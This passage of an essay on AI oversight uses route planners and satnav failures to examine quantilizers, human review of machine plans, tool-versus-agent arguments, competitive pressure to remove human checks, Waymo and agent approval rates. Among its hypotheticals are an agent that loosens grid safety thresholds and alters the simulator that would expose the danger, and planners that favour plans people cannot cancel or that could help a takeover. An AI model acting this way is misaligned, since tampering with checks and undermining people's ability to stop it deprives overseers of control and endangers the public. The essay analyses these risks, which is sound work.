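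In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this for agents whose fixed objective scores only outcomes, as in Karnofsky's pseudocode. Under their assumptions, random or simple behaviour is safe, because it takes competence to cause a catastrophe. An untrained robot falls over, while a very capable one with the wrong objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. They also imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

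Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much designers would have to tell such an agent about what they want. In a simplified version, each outcome is safe with probability *s* and achievable with probability *a*, and the designers don't know which outcomes are achievable. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability *v*, where *v* is greater than *s*, its objective must contain at least

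(1/*a*) · [*v* log<sub>2</sub>(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

bits of information about their preferences. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/*a* is there because most of the safe outcomes that designers could name will turn out to be impossible, so they have to supply many alternatives. If *s* and *a* are both one in a million and *v* is one half, the minimum is about 9 million bits.

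That is only about a megabyte, so the theorem is not alarming by itself. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic numbers are vastly larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and there might be millions or billions of alternatives. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, which is plainly false of people's preferences. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the total stays enormous, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. The assumption matters a great deal because language models learn a lot from ordinary text about what people want.

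Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that some limited amount of optimisation can beat uninformed behaviour, even if the objective contains very little information. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that amount.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed a precise way to limit a search. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the plans people would be likely to suggest. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. With *q* = 1, it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

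MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarises the guarantee. If *c*(*p*) is any cost that the score leaves out, and never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer's plan ≤ (1/*q*) · expected cost of a plan from the base distribution.

Choosing from the top fraction *q* of plans makes each plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so it multiplies the average cost by at most 1/*q*. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is. If one in 10,000 of the plans that town officials suggest would be a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking a disaster. Among all methods that satisfy this limit for every possible cost, quantilizing gets the highest expected score.

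The price is that the planner gives up its best finds. If scores follow a bell curve, the trade looks like this:

| Plans the quantilizer picks from | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Most that hidden costs can grow |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 time (no change) |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 100 times |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 1,000 times |

Each tenfold cut in *q* raises the limit on hidden costs tenfold and adds less to the score than the cut before. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, turns this into a rule for choosing *q*. If the average hidden cost of a base plan is *k*, the true value is at least the average score minus *k*/*q*. With *k* at a twentieth of a standard deviation, the guaranteed value is about 1.3 for the top tenth, −2.3 for the top hundredth and −0.05 for imitating people, so moderate selection is best here.

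These figures assume that a high score is worth having apart from the hidden cost. If the scores contain heavy-tailed errors of the kind Kwa and colleagues studied, a very selective quantilizer will tend to pick plans no better than the base average. Their threshold model resembles a quantilizer because it also accepts any plan that scores well enough.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If ordinary actions often have huge good and bad consequences that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer may multiply the bad ones without keeping the good. The LessWrong post concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Stricter selection also requires more computation. A program can pick from the top tenth by drawing a few dozen plans and ranking them, but to pick from the top billionth it would have to draw billions, or use a cleverer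 search that might not preserve the guarantee.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth ten times can multiply the harm from some sequence of choices by up to 10<sup>10</sup>. In one thought experiment, a program buys or sells a single share every minute, and another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the result as code. Each trade is ordinary, but a particular sequence of a million trades could encode a dangerous AI. Quantilizing the whole sequence as one decision would reduce the limit to a factor of 10, but the planner would then have to choose a complete plan in advance, which is impossible for most long projects.

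## A human who carries out the plan

Even a bad plan has no effect until someone carries it out. A driver using a route planner sees the road as well as the directions, and decides at every junction whether to keep following them. Karnofsky wanted a general planner to work the same way, with users reading each plan and carrying out only the ones they approve of.

### What a driver adds

"Home–B–A–Station" is a very incomplete plan. It leaves out when to brake, which lane to take and how to pass a cyclist, so the driver works these out on the way. Doing so means checking each stretch of the route against the real road just before driving it. If a lorry has shed its load between B and A, the planner's graph may still list that link at 1 minute, but the driver can see the obstruction and turn off.

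Drivers also know things the map leaves out. In Nottingham, they used the road with the gate because they could see the gate was open. Someone leaving Los Angeles during the 2017 wildfires might have seen smoke above a road that an app rated as fast because it was empty. Drivers also know the purpose of the trip and can go home if someone cancels the meeting.

A driver can also stop easily, since they can pull over almost anywhere and usually go back the same way. Few other plans are so easy to abandon. A town that gives up on roadworks after digging up half its ring road is worse off than if it had never started, and someone who abandons a plan after sending an email can't unsend it.

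Suppose one in 10,000 suggested routes leads somewhere dangerous, and the driver notices in time on 99 percent of those routes. The chance of harm on a trip is then one in a million. But the 99 percent must be the driver's success rate on dangerous routes specifically, and drivers may do worst on those, because people rely on navigation most in places they don't know. If a driver new to the area notices only half of the dangerous routes in time, the chance of harm is one in 20,000.

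### The "Death by GPS" study

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied what happens when drivers don't notice. They contacted police departments and safety agencies in the United States and Germany and found that nobody kept a database of such incidents, so they borrowed a method from public health and collected news reports. They searched LexisNexis for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 articles related to catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices or apps. After they excluded the many opinion columns and repeat reports, 158 separate incidents remained. Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science classified these by type, severity and cause.

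Of the 158 "catastrophic" incidents, 44 were fatal, killing 52 people, and another 23 caused serious injuries. There were 90 crashes, 31 cases of people getting stranded or stuck, and 25 long detours. In the rest, people drove on the wrong side of the road or trespassed. In one of the milder incidents, a group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived in Plagne, a town 715 kilometres away.

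Fifty-seven percent of the crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 15 percent in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Drivers hit a building, wall, guardrail or low bridge in 42 percent of the crashes, compared with less than 2 percent in the police sample.

The researchers could identify a technical cause for 120 of the incidents:

| Problem with the directions | Incidents |
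|---|---|
| Missing or wrong details about a road, such as its width, its surface or the height of a bridge | 64 |
| Spoken or displayed instructions that did not fit the place | 18 |
| A poor choice of route, or a route option whose risks were not apparent | 18 |
| The wrong destination, such as a town with a similar name | 15 |
| A missing or wrong road or other object on the map | 5 |

A driver can see many of the problems in the largest group, such as a narrow or unpaved lane, or a low bridge, which usually has a sign. In such cases the map was wrong and the driver also failed to catch the error. Sometimes the error was hard to catch. One man driving at night was told to turn right where a motorway slip road ran alongside a railway. He turned onto the tracks, drove ten kilometres, and jumped out before a train destroyed his car.

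Others had reason to trust the device over their own judgment. A British couple and their children spent four days stranded on a muddy track in the Australian outback because they thought their satnav had found a significant shortcut. Their guess was sensible, since people use route planners to find roads they would not have thought of. But this also means a driver may be unable to tell a clever route from a mistake. Someone with a general planner would have the same difficulty whenever its plan was surprising.

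In the reports that showed whether the driver was local, 78 percent of drivers were not. This doesn't prove that unfamiliarity makes people careless, because visitors also use navigation more. Drivers have to pay attention to use navigation safely, but the device can also distract them. Distraction contributed to 21 of the deadly incidents, and in five of those, people were using features they didn't need for the drive, such as zooming in on the map.

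The study can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows the total number of incidents or trips. Journalists may report fatal accidents more readily than others, which would exaggerate the share of deaths. But when a driver dies without witnesses, the device's role may remain unknown. Nearly all the stories came from five English-speaking countries.

News reports also leave out drivers whose checks worked, such as those who saw a flooded road and turned round. The 158 incidents are therefore consistent with drivers catching half of all dangerous routes or 99.99 percent of them. Lin and colleagues add that navigation devices have probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency help.

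### Over-reliance

In February 2026, an Amazon delivery driver in Essex, England, followed a GPS route towards Foulness Island. The correct way onto the island is through a barrier beside a security office. AccuWeather's *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto 'dangerous' mudflats* reports that the driver instead took the Broomway, a six-mile tidal path that is not meant for vehicles and that people should walk only with a guide. Parish records attribute a hundred drownings to it. The van got stuck, the driver got out safely, and Amazon arranged for a farmer to recover the vehicle.

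Many drivers make less dramatic versions of this mistake. WPXI's *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026) describes apps that kept sending drivers to a Pittsburgh-area street closed for construction. A resident counted about 40 cars passing the "road closed" signs every 15 minutes. Thai PBS World's *GPS leads driver onto motorcycle-only U-turn bridge in Samut Sakhon* describes an 83-year-old woman in Thailand who, in October, missed the signs at a bridge for motorcycles and stopped only when the underside of her car hit the road. A street vendor said hers was the fourth car to do so. All these drivers could have stopped earlier.

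Relying on directions may also weaken the knowledge drivers need to check them. Lin and colleagues cite a laboratory simulation in which navigation aids seemed to impair people's memory of their surroundings, and a field study in which drivers with GPS were less engaged with the places they passed through. Gwern Branwen thinks people in this position can make more mistakes than they correct.

His example in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and the person chose among its suggestions, and those choices still helped a great deal. By around 2007, he writes, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. By that time,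 people mostly prepared openings in advance.

### Kosoy's dilemma

Vanessa Kosoy, who rejected Google Maps as an example because people supply its model of the world, also doubts that having a human carry out the plan adds much safety. People who blindly follow a plan they can't understand become an extension of the AI. If they can understand the plan, they can review it and then just as well let the AI carry it out.

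The part about blind obedience fits the van on the Broomway, and it may fit a general planner even better. One LessWrong commenter argued that most of the benefits of a superhuman planner would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding the reasons. Those people could unknowingly help the planner take over the world.

But people can understand a plan in part. A driver may not know why the planner chose the route through B, but can still see that it follows roads and ends at the Station. If people know what each step does, they can often rule out the worst outcomes without knowing why the planner chose those steps. Knowing the steps helps less when the harm comes from their combination, as with the million ordinary share trades that together spelled out a dangerous program.

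People can also check some answers without understanding how anyone found them, as they did with the Riemann proof. Someone who follows a 20-turn solution to a Rubik's Cube may not understand any of the turns. In Kosoy's terms, that person is an extension of the machine, but this does no harm, because they can see at the end whether the solution worked and the turns affect nothing except the cube.

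When an answer is too long to check completely, people can inspect a random sample. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps and 1 percent of them are harmful. Someone who checks 300 steps at random will find at least one harmful step with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 percent.

If only one step is harmful, the same 300 checks have just a 3 percent chance of finding it. Sampling is good at exposing a planner that makes mistakes throughout the plan, but it will probably miss a single disastrous step.

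People can also test a plan they don't fully understand by taking reversible steps. The mayor could test a model's prediction that extra buses would improve commutes by running them on one road for a month, and cancel them if commutes did not improve. This doesn't work for a plan that has to happen all at once, or one whose damage appears only when it is too late to undo.

A plan that people understand can still be risky to delegate, although Kosoy also claims that they might as well do so. A review covers the plan as written, but someone still has to decide what to do when a step goes wrong. A machine that carries out the plan also needs access to bank accounts, email or traffic lights, and it could use that access for things that nobody reviewed. If the mayor's staff carry out the plan, the machine that wrote it doesn't need that access.

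Still, Kosoy is right that when people understand a plan, most of the protection comes from reviewing it. Karnofsky partly agreed, since he expected users to automate more of the process once a planner had reliably produced safe plans.

### Long lists and short summaries

A tool in Karnofsky's sense also displays other options that score well. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers what a superintelligent tool would list if told to "prevent human suffering". In his simplest case, the first plan is to kill everyone, and the second is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out the first plan, but a person reading the list would choose the second.

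Armstrong thought that a real list would be far longer. It might begin with every way of killing everyone (plague, nuclear weapons, tiny robots and so on), followed by every way of lobotomising them. An acceptable plan might not appear at all. If a bad plan had 30 details, each with two options that didn't affect its score, its variants would fill over a billion places on the list. A reader who spent one second on each would need 34 years to reach the next idea.

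Navigation apps avoid this by offering two or three noticeably different routes. A general planner could group similar plans too, but its programmers would have to specify which differences matter to people. Armstrong accepted that even a terrible list would be useful, because it would reveal that the planner had misunderstood the request, and users could correct it and try again. This is an advantage over an agent, whose users might learn of the misunderstanding only after it had acted.

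The advantage of having a human carry out the plan depends on people recognising a terrible one. Armstrong expected the top-ranked plan to be something like a request to implement an algorithm, fund a laboratory and email a politician, with no mention of killing anyone. The full explanation could be as unreadable as the tree of billions of chess moves in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, so people would have to rely on a summary. Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem.

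People could not easily train a planner to summarise well by choosing the better of two summaries, because they would not know what the summaries left out. They could train it on toy problems whose full plans they understood, but this would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future of humanity. Armstrong thought the best remaining option was to spot-check some summaries. He considered this better than an unsupervised agent, but a weak security measure.

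One commenter replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque planner. The commenter said that many AI systems of the time reasoned in a form people could read, and that people could use simpler AIs to monitor more complex ones. Another commenter answered that nearly everything beyond a few simple methods was already hard to interpret. Language models later made the first commenter's hope more plausible, because many of them write out their reasoning in words. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming less visible.

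### How the power to stop affects the plans

Armstrong also noticed that a planner may propose different plans if it takes into account that the people carrying them out can stop. His example is a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the whole population. An agent could start carrying out this plan itself, but people following it would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, even if they didn't understand its purpose. A planner that predicted this would rate the plan as ineffective and never suggest it.

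The same prediction also favours plans that people can't stop. Suppose the planner estimates how likely the mayor is to keep each measure in place. For simplicity, assume that a measure saves nothing if she drops it.

| Plan | Minutes saved per commute if she keeps it | Chance that she keeps it | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour charge | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| More buses | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
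| Rush-hour charge under a 20-year contract with a ruinous exit fee | 8 | 95% | 7.6 |

A planner that ignores the chance that the mayor will give up scores the two charges equally, and may recommend one that she is likely to drop. If it accounts for that chance, it recommends the contract, because the contract takes away her ability to change her mind. It does so even though its objective doesn't include trapping her. This happens even if the report is completely honest, so it is a separate problem from persuasion by a planner that models its reader.

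Armstrong thought that a tool would also favour plans that kept people coming back for advice, because nearly any plan goes better with a superintelligent adviser. He judged tools only slightly safer than free agents. He may have been too harsh, because designers can ask for each plan's effects assuming people complete it, and reject plans that are hard to cancel. But they would have to think of these precautions, and the predictions would be less accurate whenever people were likely to stop halfway.

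### A loop around the planner

All of these protections depend on a person still being there. Tallinn's main loop would remove that person. In its first version, which he described on 13 May 2011 in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, a trivial "master" program connected to an oracle would do the following:

1. observe the current state of the world
2. ask the oracle which action would best serve the goal
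3. carry out that action
4. return to step 1.

The oracle is unchanged and still only answers questions. The master program is only a few lines long and contains no intelligence. In Tallinn's example, it repeatedly queries the oracle about which data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. Tallinn therefore considered a safe oracle inherently unstable, because a single careless or malicious person, or a bug, could turn it into an agent.

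Karnofsky was not certain a program that could only send data packets would accomplish as much as a well-funded person with a body, but he thought it could probably find a way to overpower people.

They also disagreed about whether sensible people would build the loop. Tallinn argued on 25 May that rival groups with such planners would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time each planner spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because he expected the first reckless owner to win anyway. In June he predicted that developers would use loops for limited, clearly safe jobs, such as improving one part of a program. He did not expect them to give an AGI an open-ended task and full authority to act in the world.

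People can also remove themselves gradually and for good reasons. In a LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's essay, a system administrator described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they answer reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing havoc took long experience and many errors, and the programs still produced surprises. Another participant pointed out that a person decides on each of these changes, so a developer who wants to keep a tool as a tool can do so.

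### What it costs to wait for a person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people to make those changes. Part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes a fraction *h* of the time needed for each decision, and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

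1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the result never exceeds 1/*h*.

| Person's share of the time | Computer 10 times faster | Computer 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Branwen's example is a program that trades shares. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never more than double its speed by improving the program, and a rival without a supervisor can go much faster. The benefit of removing the person also grows as the computer improves. If the person and the computer each take a minute, removing the person doubles the speed. If a better computer needs only one second, removing the person makes the process 61 times faster.

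A slower process can still be worth it if the checks prevent expensive mistakes. Suppose each decision earns £1, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and checking halves the number of decisions a firm can make. Checking is more profitable if a mistake costs more than £500 and the checker catches every one, or more than £667 if the checker catches only half. Firms count only the losses they expect to bear themselves, so they will check too little when their mistakes mostly hurt other people.

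In 2012, without a timely human check, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour. Branwen did not find this surprising, because a high-speed trading firm can't have many human checks and stay profitable. When something goes wrong, the losses can mount before anyone works out how to intervene.

Removing people can be attractive even when it saves no time. A route takes a fraction of a millisecond to compute and perhaps 20 minutes to drive, and replacing the driver would not make the car faster. But as Branwen points out, people really want to be at their destination without having to drive, which good directions alone don't give them. He acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to remain.

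### Cars without drivers

Karnofsky called connecting a car to Google Maps "neither easy nor tempting", and he was right only about the difficulty. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, after years of practice. But the idea was tempting enough that Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

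Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles that people would normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

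The size of the difference is less certain. Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the study does not show how Waymo compares with attentive drivers. The cars in that study did not use highways and often drove on slow streets. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small.

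On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Neither incident caused an injury or a collision, but on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused its freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had also paused them in May after similar incidents. It then made changes and gradually resumed the rides, but its cars continued to enter construction zones.

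The drivers near Pittsburgh who passed the "road closed" signs made much the same mistake, so having a person at the wheel doesn't always prevent it. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault can affect the whole fleet, and the company can also correct it in every car at once. Regulators can take all of Waymo's cars off the freeway with one order, which they can't do with all the drivers who trust their satnavs too much.

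Remote staff can help a Waymo car that runs into trouble, which is why Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, calls the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous. But nobody in the car checks each turn before it happens. Waymo can do without that check because its cars can only drive, and because engineers spent years testing their driving. Engineers would have a much larger range of actions to test in a general planner connected to email and bank accounts.

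### Approving what agents do

Software agents often ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, so the user can check each step. Many users give up this check. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examined how people used Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

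Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They still supervised the agent, but instead of approving every action, they let it work and stepped in when something looked wrong.

When Claude Code does ask for permission, users approve 93 percent of its requests, Anthropic reported in March 2026. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so approving them wasn't necessarily careless. But someone who has just approved dozens of harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely, much as a driver stops questioning an app that has been right all year.

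Stepping in after an agent has acted works well for most programming, because a programmer can restore the previous version of a file with one command. It works much less well if the agent has already emailed a customer or deleted the only copy of a database.
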